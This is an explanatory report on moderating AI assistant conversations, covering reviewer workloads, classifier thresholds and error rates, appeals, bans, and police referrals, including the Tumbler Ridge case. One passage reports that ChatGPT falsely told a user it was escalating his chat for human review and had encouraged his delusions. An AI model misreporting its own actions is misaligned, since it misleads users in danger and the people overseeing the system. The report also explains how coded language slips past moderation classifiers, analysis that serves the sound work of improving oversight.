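Blackwell has worked at Facebook and Twitter and now leads trust and safety operations at Mozilla. She held six online workshops in June and July 2022 with 33 people who had a combined 230 years of experience in content moderation. They came from technology companies, universities and nonprofits, and nine had been moderators.

The participants met in groups of four to seven, listed obstacles to good moderation and voted on which mattered most. In pairs, they drew the path that content takes through the current process, then redrew it as if money and technology were unlimited. Finally, they discussed which improvements companies could make within one, five or ten years. Blackwell read the transcripts and sorted their comments into themes.

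Many of the participants' complaints fit the Board's rulings. Participants said that reviewers lack context and the time to look for it. Mark Handel, a researcher at Meta, said that coded language can change faster than people can detect it, and that friendly banter is sometimes hard to tell from harm. A journalist complained that people in the United States write most policies for users worldwide, and not in those users' languages. Another participant said that companies couldn't have policies specific to a country or culture, although ideas of shame and privacy are very different in Saudi Arabia and Finland, for example.

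Matthew Katsaros, who had worked at Facebook and Twitter, thought most moderation happens far too late. He said companies discuss the final decision but not the days or months that led up to it. That is a particular problem for grooming and other harm that builds up slowly.

The participants blamed much of this on business priorities, saying that executives prefer new products to safety work and rely too much on outside contractors. They wanted moderation to be both consistent and sensitive to context, but those aims conflict when a reviewer has a few seconds to apply a literal rule. Some favoured smaller communities with their own rules, which would reduce the conflict because members share more background.

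The workshops show what experienced people worry about, but not how common each problem is. Blackwell at first approached only industry participants she already knew, because speaking openly could put their jobs at risk. Most of the 33 participants were Western, white and highly educated. Blackwell acknowledges that the low-paid contractors who make most moderation decisions were largely absent. The discussions also took place before ChatGPT's release, so they don't cover how language models have changed the work.

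### The strain on reviewers

Participants also described burnout and frequent staff turnover. These harm the workers first, but turnover also makes a team worse at recognizing coded language. A moderator who has spent two years on Croatian posts knows what a tractor can mean, and the team loses that knowledge when the moderator leaves.

TheWrap, a news site, interviewed Mathenge, who led a team in Nairobi that labelled text to help train OpenAI's models. For nine hours a day, five days a week, the team read and categorised explicit passages, including descriptions of child rape. He refused to repeat some of what he had read. Popular Science's *Building ChatGPT’s AI content filters devastated workers’ mental health*, which summarises an investigation by Time, reports that workers read 150 to 250 disturbing passages a day and took home $1.32 to $2 an hour. Counselling was reportedly available,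 but workers still suffered lasting distress.

These workers sorted training examples rather than reviewing live conversations, and the accounts don't show what share of the workers suffered lasting harm. But a person who reviews flagged chats for an AI company sees some of the same material, with the added burden that a real user may be in danger while they read.

### What OpenAI says its reviewers see

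According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026), trained staff assess accounts and conversations that automated systems have flagged. They look at the flagged interaction, the surrounding conversation and any relevant patterns in the user's behaviour over time. OpenAI says reviewers need this context because automated systems may not fully capture intent or nuance.

The reviewer can decide that the user broke the rules or may commit violence, send the case for more detailed human review, lower its priority, or dismiss it. If a case suggests serious real-world harm, staff investigate further and use structured criteria to assess the risk. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. Users can appeal against enforcement decisions.

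An OpenAI reviewer may have to judge what a person is likely to do next, which requires considering intent. Ordinary Facebook reviewers decide whether a post breaks a rule and aren't supposed to evaluate intent. Meta leaves that sort of judgement to its escalation teams.

The wider view should prevent some of the mistakes in the Board's cases. The line about "ta-yote" might look like ethnic abuse on its own, but the whole post discusses government policy. However, a person's future behaviour is harder to judge consistently than a sentence. OpenAI's account doesn't cover how often its reviewers agree, how long they have for each case or how it matches them with languages. A reviewer who relied on a translation of a Burmese chat could repeat Facebook's mistake even after reading the entire conversation.

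Reviewers also need time to use what they can see. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" that has to read through millions of ChatGPT messages and can't keep up with the disturbing ones. OpenAI said in August 2025 that a "small team" reviewed conversations in which users seemed to be planning to harm others.

These accounts can both be true. OpenAI describes what its reviewers do once they open a case, while the Pulitzer Center's headline is about reaching people in time. A careful assessment of the whole conversation doesn't help much if it happens after the user has acted.

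Extra context also makes the delay worse. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Adler (2025) analysed the transcripts of Allan Brooks, whose delusions ChatGPT had encouraged for nearly a month, including the belief that the fate of the world depended on him. The transcripts run to more than a million words, so a reviewer reading 250 words a minute would need about 67 hours to read them once. In practice, software has to select or summarise what the reviewer sees, so the reviewer can miss the decisive passage even when the company has the whole record.

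Brooks's experience also shows that an assistant can mislead users about human review. When he asked ChatGPT to report what had happened, it told him it was escalating the conversation to OpenAI for review. According to Adler, this was false. A user in danger could take such a promise to mean that help was coming. An assistant should therefore never tell users that a review will happen unless it can request one, and a working report button would be even better.

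Social media users can also challenge a company's decision to leave a harmful post up. All three of the Board's rulings began with a user's appeal, and in the Knin and emoji cases, the people who appealed had seen a harmful post that Meta wouldn't remove. An AI assistant's user can appeal against a ban, but nobody outside the company knows when a reviewer has wrongly dismissed a flag. The company could partly make up for this by having a separate team, perhaps from outside, recheck a random sample of dismissed cases. That team would need different instructions from the original reviewers, or it might agree with them, as the Croatian reviewers did with one another.

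### The privacy cost of fuller context

Sarah, whose story opens the Pulitzer Center article, used to feel that she read people's diaries for a living. Many users would probably agree with the comparison. Gizmodo quotes a former OpenAI researcher who called ChatGPT's conversations "an archive of human candor that has no precedent". She was warning about advertising, but her point also applies to human review. The chats also contain secrets about friends, partners and relatives who may never have used the assistant.

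People outside the safety staff also read chats. Cox reported in *Inside 'Project Lily'* (September 2026) that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real conversations, sometimes whole ones, and rate ChatGPT's replies. The work is meant to improve the model, for example by making it less inclined to flatter users. The contractors don't see usernames, and OpenAI says it tries to remove personal information first, but it admits that sensitive details can get through. Anthropic told Cox that it also uses human review to improve its models. Someone who works with the prompts didn't think ChatGPT users knew that people were reading their chats.

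Companies at least owe users a clear explanation. Europe's top court ruled in 2025 that the company that collects people's data must inform them (Constantin, 2026, *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*). An explanation would also help users understand that a safety reviewer and a contractor who rates replies may see different things.

Safety reviewers can't rely on the same protections as those contractors, because personal details are sometimes the evidence. For example, removing names would make a murder story look harmless even if the victim was the user's neighbour.

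A company could reduce the intrusion by first showing reviewers only the flagged exchange and a few messages around it, and requiring them to record a reason before opening the rest. Suppose reviewers receive 1,000 flagged chats of 100 messages each, all from different users, and 950 of those users have done nothing wrong. Reading every chat in full would expose 95,000 of the innocent users' messages. If ten messages were enough to clear 760 of these users, and reviewers read the other 190 chats in full, they would see 26,600 of their messages.

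Ten messages can also make a dangerous user look innocent. The man who described his rage at his former partner and, forty messages later, asked when somebody's shift ended would probably pass the first stage. Software could search the earlier messages for threats and show the reviewer only the relevant lines, which would keep more of the chat private than opening all of it. But the reviewer would then depend on the software again, and if it missed the coded threat, the reviewer would see a question about working hours and close the case.

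## Setting thresholds, and the cost of wrong flags

The threshold for a flag and the base rate of harmful chats affect how many chats reviewers have to read and how many of those are innocent.

### A million chats, a hundred of them harmful

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose people have 1,000,000 chats with an assistant in one day, and 100 of them are harmful. A classifier flags 90% of the harmful chats (its recall) and 1% of the harmless ones (its false-alarm rate). It therefore flags 90 harmful chats and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so about 0.9% of the chats it flags are harmful (its precision).

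A reviewer who spends five minutes on each chat can read 96 in an eight-hour day. The company would need about 105 reviewers to get through these flags, and at least 15 of them would go the whole day without seeing a harmful chat.

The company could add a second check, perhaps a slower model that reads only the flagged chats. Suppose it has 90% recall and a 2% false-alarm rate.

| Stage | Harmful chats | Harmless chats | Share that is harmful |
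|---|---|---|---|
| All chats | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
| After the first check | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| After the second check | 81 | about 200 | 29% |

Three reviewers could now read everything. In exchange, the company misses 19 harmful chats instead of 10.

Raising the threshold of the first check would also reduce the load. If that cut the false alarm rate to 0.1% and recall to 60%, the classifier would flag 60 harmful chats and about 1,000 harmless ones. It would miss 40 harmful chats, and 94% of its flags would still be wrong.

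The 29% optimistically assumes that the two checks make mistakes independently, so that a harmless chat wrongly flagged by the first is no more likely than any other to be wrongly flagged by the second. But if the first check flagged a murder scene in a novel, it probably did so because the scene looks like a threat, and a second model with similar training may well flag it too. If the second check kept half of the wrong flags instead of 2%, about 5,000 harmless chats would remain and precision would be only 1.6%. A company should therefore measure the second check's false-alarm rate on chats that the first wrongly flagged, since the rate on ordinary chats will be misleadingly low. It also helps to give the second check information the first didn't have, such as the rest of the conversation.

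### A full day of Twitter

Classifiers on real platforms are often much worse than the invented one. For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) sampled 540,000 tweets from all 375 million public tweets posted on one day in September 2022. The samples covered eight languages and four countries where people mainly tweet in English. Three trained native speakers of the tweet's language labelled each tweet under Twitter's policy at the time. On average across the languages, 0.29% of tweets were hateful.

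Five months later, 80% of the hateful tweets were still online. Scam tweets were 29 percentage points more likely to have disappeared than comparable neutral tweets, and adult content was 17 points more likely, but hateful tweets showed no detectable difference. Tweets that all three annotators had called hateful stayed up as often as those that only one had. Users had deleted some of the missing tweets themselves, and Twitter changed owners about a month into the period, so the figures don't describe a single policy. Still, they give little evidence that Twitter was looking for hate and removing it.

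The researchers then tested whether software could have done the job alone, using the most popular open classifiers, Google's Perspective and OpenAI's GPT-5.1. No threshold on any classifier gave both high precision and high recall, and GPT-5.1 found most of the hate only by also flagging many tweets that weren't hateful. The main problem was tweets that were offensive but attacked no protected group, which made up 38% of the highest-scoring 0.5% of tweets. The classifiers also wrongly flagged tweets that quoted hate or made sense only in context.

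The classifiers were much better at ranking. About half of the hateful tweets had scores in the top 3.2%. At the average base rate, a reviewer reading only those top-scoring tweets would find about one hateful tweet in every 22, compared with one in 345 when reading at random. That rate is far too low for automatic removal, but it makes human review much more productive.

Tonneau and colleagues simulated such a process. Software ranked each tweet by

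hate score × log(1 + engagement)

where engagement is the number of likes, replies and shares in the first ten minutes. Reviewers started at the top, reading 100 tweets an hour, and three of them judged each tweet. One reviewer's working day therefore settled about 267 tweets. For staffing, the researchers used the moderator numbers that the company reported for each language in 2023 and assumed that 31% of moderators' work concerned hate speech.

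With that staff, the process prevented an average of 24.5% of engagement with hateful tweets in the six languages with staffing figures. English, French and German users would have seen noticeably less hate, but Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese users would have seen almost as much as before. To get a result similar to German's, which took about 1,000 moderators, Arabic would need at least ten times as many, because there are more Arabic tweets and the classifiers rank them less well.

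Preventing 80% of the engagement in all eight languages would cost an estimated 7.9% of Twitter's 2021 revenue, or 1.3% for English alone. Tonneau and colleagues conclude that hate persists because of how platforms spend their money, not because of technical limits. This is convincing for English and German, but in Arabic many of the extra staff would be needed because the classifier is weak, which is a technical limit even if spending can make up for it. The simulation also assumes that reviewers are always right and act before anyone else sees the tweet. But it assigns three reviewers to each tweet, which is generous, and with one the cost for all eight languages falls to 2.6% of revenue.

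An AI company can't cut review costs by prioritizing the content that gets the most engagement, as this process does. Two thirds of the hateful tweets got no engagement in their first ten minutes, and 11% of the hateful tweets got 80% of the engagement, so reviewers could ignore most of the hate and still protect most readers. Chats with an assistant have no such audience. A closer comparison is the cost of having reviewers see 80% of all hateful tweets, whether or not anyone read them, which was 16.6% of revenue. The company could instead rank chats by the severity of the possible harm, but it would have to estimate that from the text.

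### What Twitch's filter blocked and missed

Changing the threshold can't fix a classifier that relies on the wrong features. Twitch, the site of the 2021 hate raids, gives its streamers a filter called AutoMod with several strictness settings. *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (Shukla, Chong and colleagues, 2025) tested AutoMod in channels that only the research team could see. One bot posted more than 107,000 comments from four research datasets, a second recorded which comments appeared, and a third recorded which ones AutoMod blocked and why. The main tests used the strictest setting.

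AutoMod caught 22% of the hateful comments. In the two collections of implied hate, which rarely contain slurs, it missed about 94%. To find out what triggered the filter, the researchers took 110 hateful comments without slurs that AutoMod had let through and replaced the name of the targeted group with a slur. AutoMod then blocked all of them.

AutoMod also blocked harmless comments that contained sensitive words. Twitch's rules allow such words when the speaker clearly means them as empowering or affectionate. The researchers picked 20 sensitive phrases and had the language model GPT-4o write inoffensive sentences that used them, such as sentences for teaching. AutoMod blocked 89.5% of these sentences at a middle setting and 98.5% at the strictest. The sentences were deliberately difficult, so these aren't the error rates for everyday chat. Across the four collections, AutoMod blocked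 16% of the harmless comments.

Streamers could do little about this, because moving from the mildest active setting to the strictest improved AutoMod's performance by only 1.1%. Shukla and colleagues also mixed 100 hateful comments with 100 harmless ones and found that AutoMod blocked the same 35 as before. They conclude that it ignores the conversation. The test is weak, since unrelated comments shouldn't change what AutoMod blocks anyway, but nothing else in the audit suggests that it uses context.

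The problem extends beyond Twitch. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent five million queries to five commercial moderation services, including those of OpenAI, Google and Amazon. The services often treated a group's name, such as "black", as a sign of hate. All five missed too much implied hate and flagged too many reclaimed slurs and too much counter-speech, although OpenAI's and Amazon's did slightly better. The researchers want providers to give customers better guidance on thresholds.

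### Whose harmless messages get flagged

Wrong flags affect some groups more than others. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, found that a widely used open classifier rated African American English, on average, as 1.8 times more toxic than standard American English. Ghimire argues that applying one threshold to everyone, which may seem neutral, turns these skewed scores into discrimination.

Raising the threshold for one dialect would be a poor remedy because it would also let through more of the abuse aimed at that dialect's speakers, as Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) point out in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*. They think wrongful flags and missed harm both occur because classifiers score messages by how they look instead of what they do. In one study they review, a toxicity tool rated many drag queens' Twitter accounts as more toxic than those of white nationalists because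 it treated friendly mock insults as real ones.

Sabadin and colleagues tested five open systems in eleven languages on messages that look alike but differ in whether they attack anyone. In 51 of the 55 system-language pairs, the system was worse than an individual native speaker at telling them apart. More capable systems did better in nine of the languages but stayed close to guessing in Arabic and in Hindi written with Latin letters, so the gap between languages widened. The study didn't test whether a system designed to recognise behaviour would treat languages more equally. Two of the three researchers work for a company, Tuteliq, and the third for a university.

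The newest results on reclaimed slurs are no better. *Policy Over Purpose* tested eight systems on 300 posts that members of the relevant communities had labelled. The systems' agreement with those labels ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, where 0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. One system, WildGuard, flagged every reclaimed use as harmful. This is especially relevant to monitoring AI assistants because its developers built it mainly to check conversations between people and language models, although the test gave it stand-alone posts.

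With another system, Google's ShieldGemma, the researchers added a sentence to the policy saying that reclaimed language is allowed. This worked much like raising the threshold, because the scores ShieldGemma gave to hateful uses fell by 0.06 on average, while those it gave to reclaimed uses fell by 0.13. Its F1 score rose from 0.45 to 0.64, but the change brought the same risk of missing real abuse as a higher threshold.

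The correct answers are themselves uncertain. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, 2026) reports that the community members who labelled those 300 posts often disagreed with one another. Agreement was lowest for the slur against Black people, at 0.06 on a scale where 1 is perfect, though only six to nine people completed the task for each slur. A system can hardly match a community's judgement when the community is divided, so some of the apparent errors in the audit are ordinary disagreement. Disagreement can't excuse WildGuard's results, however, because WildGuard made no distinction at all.

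Moderation systems can wrongly flag counter-speech because people often repeat a claim to reject it. The sentence "The charge that Jews are born greedy arises from medieval stereotypes" contains the hateful claim almost word for word. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) found that Perspective's toxicity score flagged 20% of such replies to hate, while GPT-4 flagged 9%. Prompts that explained the difference between using words and mentioning them reduced the errors. Current models probably make fewer errors, but the Twitter study shows that quotation still causes errors in the classifiers that platforms can run cheaply.

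### Harmless chats that look harmful

People other than novelists and researchers also have good reasons to discuss harm with an assistant. A security specialist looking for faults in a device will ask some of the same questions as a burglar. A man who has just argued with his brother about their father's will may type "I could strangle him." An abuse survivor preparing a police statement may paste in every threat her former husband sent.

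Questions about the news can also cause a threshold that worked the day before to produce too many wrong flags. Suppose that after an attack on a concert, 5,000 people ask an assistant how the attacker got past security, and the classifier flags a fifth of them. The company gets 1,000 extra flags in a day without any increase in danger. Raising the threshold to reduce the flags would lower recall.

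None of these studies measured how often monitors wrongly flag such chats. The social media results suggest that the rate will be well above average, because these people use the words that classifiers have learned to associate with harm. If monitors wrongly flag 1% of all chats, they could still flag almost none of the chats about recipes and one in five of the chats about writing crime fiction. A company should therefore measure the rate separately for each use.

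### What appeals and audits can measure

Companies can learn about wrong flags from appeals. Anthropic banned 11.4 million Claude accounts in the first half of 2026, received 398,000 appeals and granted 42,000 of them, according to 新智元's *离谱，Claude半年封杀1140万账号！申诉后仅4.2万翻案* (2026), a Chinese news article about the company's transparency report. These figures can't show that appealing is nearly pointless, although the article treats the low success rate as a sign that it is.

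They don't give the share of wrongful bans either. Users won 10.5% of their appeals. If the same share of all bans were wrong, Anthropic would have wrongly banned about 1.2 million accounts. If every wrongly banned user appealed and won, the number would be 42,000, or 0.4% of the bans. The truth could be near either figure. Spammers who open accounts in bulk have little reason to appeal, which would make appealed bans more likely to be wrong than bans overall. But some innocent users will give up without appealing, and others will lose appeals they should have won.

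An appeal to an AI corrects few mistakes if that AI tends to make the same ones as the AI that made the original decision. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when Meta's AI deleted Facebook or Instagram accounts by mistake, the owners could often appeal only to more AI.

Even a perfect appeals process would reveal only wrongful action, since nobody appeals when the monitor misses a harmful chat. If a company judged its monitor by appeals alone, it could improve its figures by raising the threshold until it flagged almost nobody. Sabadin and colleagues found a similar distortion between languages. If a report counts only wrong flags, the language a classifier handles worst can appear to be treated most fairly, because the classifier may flag little of it.

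To find missed harm, reviewers have to read some chats that nobody flagged. They can choose these at random, but harmful chats are so rare that even a large sample may contain none. In the invented example, the first check left 989,911 chats unflagged, and 10 of those were harmful. Reviewers who read 10,000 of the unflagged chats at random would invade the privacy of 10,000 users and most likely find no harmful chats. That result would be statistically consistent with anything from zero to about 300 missed chats, so the classifier's recall could be anywhere between 23% and 100%.

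The company can learn more by reading a larger share of the chats that scored just below the threshold and a smaller share of the rest, then correcting for the uneven sampling when it calculates the total. This works if the classifier ranks well, as those in the Twitter study did. But coded messages may get very low scores, and the audit would then miss most of them too. The company can test for codes by writing examples itself and counting how many get through, as the Twitch researchers did, though that covers only the codes it knows about.

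Auditing the flagged chats is much easier. A random sample of a few hundred would be enough to show that nearly all the flags from the first check were wrong. Either audit can only be as accurate as the auditors' judgement. Even the trained annotators in the Twitter study agreed only moderately about what was hateful, so an audit by one hurried reviewer could produce a precise-looking figure that a second reviewer would dispute.

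### Why a careful reply needs less evidence than a ban

The right threshold also depends on what the company will do with a flag. Let p be the probability that a flagged chat is harmful, B the harm that a response prevents if it is, and C the damage the response does if it isn't. On average, the response does more good than damage when

p > C / (B + C)

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a more careful reply prevents 20 units of harm in a dangerous chat and causes an innocent user 1 unit of annoyance. The careful reply is then worthwhile whenever p is above 1/21, or about 5%. A ban might prevent 50 units of harm but do 200 units of harm to an innocent user, so its threshold is 80%. After the first check in the example, p is only 0.9%, too low for either response. After the second it is 29%, which is high enough for a careful reply but far too low for a ban. The company would need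 a person to read the chat before banning the user.

A wrongful ban can do great harm when one account holds a person's email, photographs and files. In November 2026 a developer lost access to a Google account while trying to use the company's coding tool, Antigravity. Sharma (2026), in *A Google account ban just went viral*, reports that Google called the suspension "a mistake on our part" and attributed it to its protections against account hijacking, not the developer's use of AI. Google says that people who misuse one of its AI tools lose access only to that tool, and only after a warning. A narrower penalty like this does less harm when it is wrong, so it needs less evidence.

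OpenAI has made such mistakes too. In October 2026 it banned a security researcher for "Cyber Abuse" after the researcher had used its tools to study the software on their own television. Eleven days later it restored the account and apologised in an email that the researcher published, according to 新智元's *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听* (2026). OpenAI has also confirmed on its status page that it wrongly suspended some accounts because of an unspecified issue, and that it restored them. The first case is more useful here because harmless research had looked like an attack. Asking whose television it was would have taken only a few seconds of the researcher's time.

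The formula works only if p is a real probability, and a classifier's score often isn't one. A score of 0.8 may not mean that 80% of such chats are harmful. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026) tested two models that return a decision with a confidence value instead of written text. One model's confidence was useful in several tests for deciding which cases a person should review, but it didn't consistently match how often the model was right. The other model's confidence was less useful. A company has to check the scores against audited chats, and again when the mix of chats changes, as it would after the concert attack.

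The values of B and C are moral judgements, and users may disagree with the company about them. A careful reply does a novelist very little harm, but a survivor who gets a helpline number instead of an answer may feel that the assistant doesn't want to hear about it. The harm also adds up if the same people keep getting such replies. Someone whose dialect raises every score could get slightly more guarded replies for years without ever receiving a ban they could appeal.

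## What follows a flag: warnings, bans and referrals to police

An AI company has several options between a more careful reply and a ban, and it can also involve people outside the company.

| Response | What happens | What a wrong flag costs the user |
|---|---|---|
| Changed reply | The assistant leaves out details or asks a question | A less useful answer |
| Warning | A notice explains the rule and the consequences | Worry or embarrassment |
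| Crisis resources | The assistant suggests a local helpline | Little the first time, more if it keeps happening |
| Ended chat | The user can't continue the conversation | Lost work and an abrupt rejection |
| Suspension | The user loses access for hours or days | Interrupted work |
| Ban | The user loses the account | Loss of old chats and a paid service |
| Notice to a trusted person | A parent or chosen contact gets an alert | Exposure of something private |
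| Referral | The company reports the user to police | A police visit, perhaps an arrest |

The company can restore an account after a mistake, but it can't make a mother forget what she has learned about her son. A ban also prevents the company from helping the user or seeing what they do next, whereas a careful reply from the assistant lets the conversation continue, so a monitor can check whether the user calms down.

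OpenAI's response depends on the type of danger. For users at risk of suicide, OpenAI says ChatGPT offers local crisis resources, encourages them to contact professionals or people they trust, and in the most serious cases tells them to seek emergency help. If software and trained reviewers detect possible acute distress in a teenager whose account is linked to a parent's, the parent may get an alert by email, text message or push notification. Parents can't read the chats and receive only the information they need to keep the teenager safe. In April 2026 the company announced a similar feature for adults that would let them name a trusted contact in advance.

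Choosing the contact in advance gives the user some control, which a surprise call to the police does not. But the most isolated users may have nobody to name, and others may have named a partner who later becomes a danger to them. A teenager's parent can also be the cause of the distress.

### Strikes and warnings

Social media companies usually punish repeated violations in steps. On YouTube, a first violation typically brings a warning. The next violation brings a strike, which blocks uploads for a week. A second strike within 90 days blocks uploads for two weeks, and a third removes the channel. This gives people who misunderstood a rule a chance to learn it.

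Meta said in 2023 that nearly 80% of Facebook users with few strikes did not break its rules again in the next 60 days. The figure is encouraging, but many of these users might have followed the rules even without a strike.

The evidence on removing posts is better. In *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (2023), Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West studied 412 million Facebook comments, comparing those that scored just above the threshold for automatic action with those just below it. The two groups were nearly alike, so any later difference was probably due to the action. Deleting a comment led its author to comment less and break fewer rules, and the drop in rule-breaking lasted longer. Hiding a comment had no clear effect. The results apply to borderline comments, though, and someone planning an attack is unlikely to respond the same way.

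OpenAI now uses steps like these for people who try to find child abuse material. Its *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*, published in November 2026, describes measures that interrupt harmful behaviour and direct people to help. According to Newsroom America, ChatGPT warns the user about the consequences, and OpenAI removes the flagged conversation and pauses access for 24 hours, during which specialist support stays available. Repeated violations can lead to longer restrictions, closure of the account or a report to the authorities.

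Joel Scanlan of the University of Tasmania, who advised on this approach, had led an evaluation of similar warnings on Pornhub's British site. Searches for abuse material fell during that trial, and most people who saw one warning did not appear to search again in the same session. The data couldn't show whether they went to another site. A ChatGPT user could likewise switch to another assistant, but a warning may still reach someone early enough to make them seek help.

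Victims also talk about abuse, and a classifier may mistake their messages for an offender's. A child who describes abuse by an uncle and then loses access for 24 hours would probably conclude that telling someone was a mistake. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have jointly commissioned guidance from the Tech Coalition on how assistants should respond when someone discloses abuse.

OpenAI also announced on 30 October 2026 that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat automatically when the user seems fixated on violence or on seriously harming another person. If this happens several times, OpenAI may pause the account (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*). Since July, OpenAI has alerted parents with linked accounts if it deactivates their teenager's account over violence, and it is working on alerts for pauses too.

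OpenAI has not published evidence that ending a chat makes anyone safer. Ending it may interrupt a person who is working himself into a rage, or it may take away the only conversation in which something was urging him to calm down. It could also harm some people with obsessive-compulsive disorder, who have unwanted thoughts of hurting someone they love and repeatedly ask for reassurance that they won't. These thoughts typically horrify them, but a monitor could easily mistake the repetition for a fixation.

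### Reports the law requires and reports it allows

American online services must report apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children once they know about it. The law doesn't require them to search for it, although many do. They usually don't have to predict what the user will do, because possessing or sharing the material is already a crime.

Companies make serious mistakes. In 2022 the New York Times described a father in San Francisco who had photographed his toddler's swollen genitals for a doctor. Google flagged the pictures, closed his account and reported him. The police cleared him, but Google refused to restore the account.

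The Center received more than 36 million reports in 2023. Researchers at Stanford found the following year that police struggled to pick out the urgent ones, partly because many reports contained too little information. A company that sends police many more referrals without explaining which matter most could make the serious cases harder to find.

Better classifiers can somewhat reduce mistaken flags. Newsroom America reports OpenAI's estimate that its new image classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding about the same number of abusive ones. A flagged image would then be about twice as likely to show abuse. At invideo AI, a company that tested the classifier, one in four flagged cases led to a ban, so people still need to check the flags before the company acts.

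Threats of violence fall under looser rules. American law lets a service give police a user's messages without a warrant if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury requires the disclosure. Police can request the messages, or the company can disclose them on its own initiative, which is a referral. The law generally doesn't require disclosure, so each company largely decides when a threat is serious enough to refer to police.

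OpenAI says it notifies police when conversations indicate an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others." Anthropic's privacy policy allows disclosure that the company believes in good faith is "reasonably necessary" to prevent serious harm to any person or to property (Constantin, 2026, *‘You are never truly anonymous’*). Anthropic's wording covers more situations because it includes property and doesn't require the harm to be imminent. But the policy only permits disclosure, so users can't tell from it which threats Anthropic would report.

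### Facebook's calls to emergency services

Facebook has the longest record of acting on signs of suicide risk. In 2017 it began using software to find posts and live videos suggesting that someone might be considering suicide. Friends' comments, such as "Are you OK?", were among the strongest signals. Trained staff reviewed the flagged posts and could send the person support resources or, in urgent cases, contact local emergency services. Facebook did not run the system in the European Union because of privacy laws there.

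In late 2018 Mark Zuckerberg said Facebook had helped responders reach about 3,500 people in a year. This shows that a platform can send help on a large scale, but not how many of these people were in danger or how many the visits helped. The New York Times reported that year that a woman in Ohio told police she wasn't thinking of suicide, but an officer told her she had to go to hospital for an evaluation anyway. The officer may have been right to be cautious, but a study that measured only whether responders reached people would count her case as a success. The biostatistician Ian Barnett and the psychiatrist John Torous argued in 2019 that Facebook should have disclosed far more about how the system worked and whether it helped.

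An assistant has no comments from friends to go on, so it would have to judge the danger from the user's own words. OpenAI has also been more reluctant to involve police, saying in August 2025 that it was not referring self-harm cases to them, out of respect for users' privacy. A visit from armed officers can frighten or endanger a person in crisis, which is a good reason to try a helpline or trusted contact first. This is riskier if the user ignores the helpline and has named no contact.

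### The Tumbler Ridge case

In February 2026 a former ChatGPT user carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the attacker's account eight months earlier.

In a letter to Canada's AI minister dated 26 February, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote that an automated system had detected the account in June 2025 and that human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. According to the letter, OpenAI banned the account but did not refer it to the police, because it "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold.

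According to press reports, OpenAI staff had debated whether to contact police. In a lawsuit filed in California in September 2026, British Columbia's government alleges that the review team recommended a referral to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police and that OpenAI's leadership refused. These allegations have not been proven or tested in court (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). In its reply, OpenAI expressed sympathy and committed to working with governments, but did not address the claim about its leadership.

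The company's explanation and the province's claim could both be true. Reviewers might have recommended a referral because the chats alarmed them, and managers might have refused because the chats contained no definite plan. If so, the software and the reviewers both detected the danger, and the failure was in the managers' decision. The managers might have known the threshold for referral well but read less of the conversation than the reviewers had.

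At some point the attacker opened a second ChatGPT account. O'Leary wrote in a letter that OpenAI has a system for detecting people who return after a ban, but that the company found this account only after the attacker's name became public. It then gave the account to the police. The letter doesn't describe what the attacker did with the second account, so it is unclear how much a better system would have changed.

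Ban evasion is a bigger problem for an AI assistant than for a social network. A harasser who loses a social media account also loses followers and has to find an audience again. A banned ChatGPT user loses old chats but can open a new account and get equally good answers. The ban hurts the company's monitoring more than it hurts the user, because the new account carries none of the earlier warning signs unless the company links it to the old one.

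A ban without a referral was a poor compromise if OpenAI thought there was any real chance of violence. It stopped one account from helping the user, but it also removed that account as a source of later evidence, and no outside body was watching the user. OpenAI could still have banned the account and then, for a period, checked more closely for a new one.

We can't tell whether a police visit would have prevented the shooting. The province says in its lawsuit that "one telephone call" could have prevented it, but that depends on what police knew, what powers they had and what they would have found eight months before the attack. OpenAI wants the courts in British Columbia to hear the families' lawsuits, partly because the shooting involves questions about local police, mental health treatment and gun regulation. Those questions matter to the outcome, but they don't settle whether OpenAI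 should have called the police.

The chats would help show whether OpenAI misjudged the case under its old threshold or had set it too high. British Columbia's attorney general said the province had asked for them and OpenAI had refused.

### A more flexible threshold

OpenAI changed its criteria for referring accounts to police after the ban. O'Leary wrote that experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement had begun helping the company refine them "several months" before the letter. The new criteria are more flexible because a user may pose an imminent risk without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack in the chat. OpenAI would now refer the account it banned in June 2025.

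Suppose a user writes for weeks about hating his school, praises past attackers and says people will soon remember his name, but never mentions a date or a weapon. A reviewer looking for a definite plan would find very little, though the messages taken together might reasonably cause alarm. Anyone who knows that police look for concrete plans also has a reason to leave them out, much as people who use coded language rely on moderators to read it literally.

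The flexible criteria also apply to more harmless users. A novelist might have a narrator write the same things as a dangerous user, and a teenager might write them after a humiliating day and feel better by the weekend. So the reviewer has to consider what else the person has said and whether the danger seems to be growing.

If "several months" in the letter means that the revision began in 2025, OpenAI may have had the looser criteria before the attack. O'Leary wrote that the company would refer the account "if it were discovered today", but didn't mention any check of cases it had already closed. Whenever a company lowers its threshold, it should recheck recent cases that fell just short of the old one. There should be relatively few, and reviewers have already read them.

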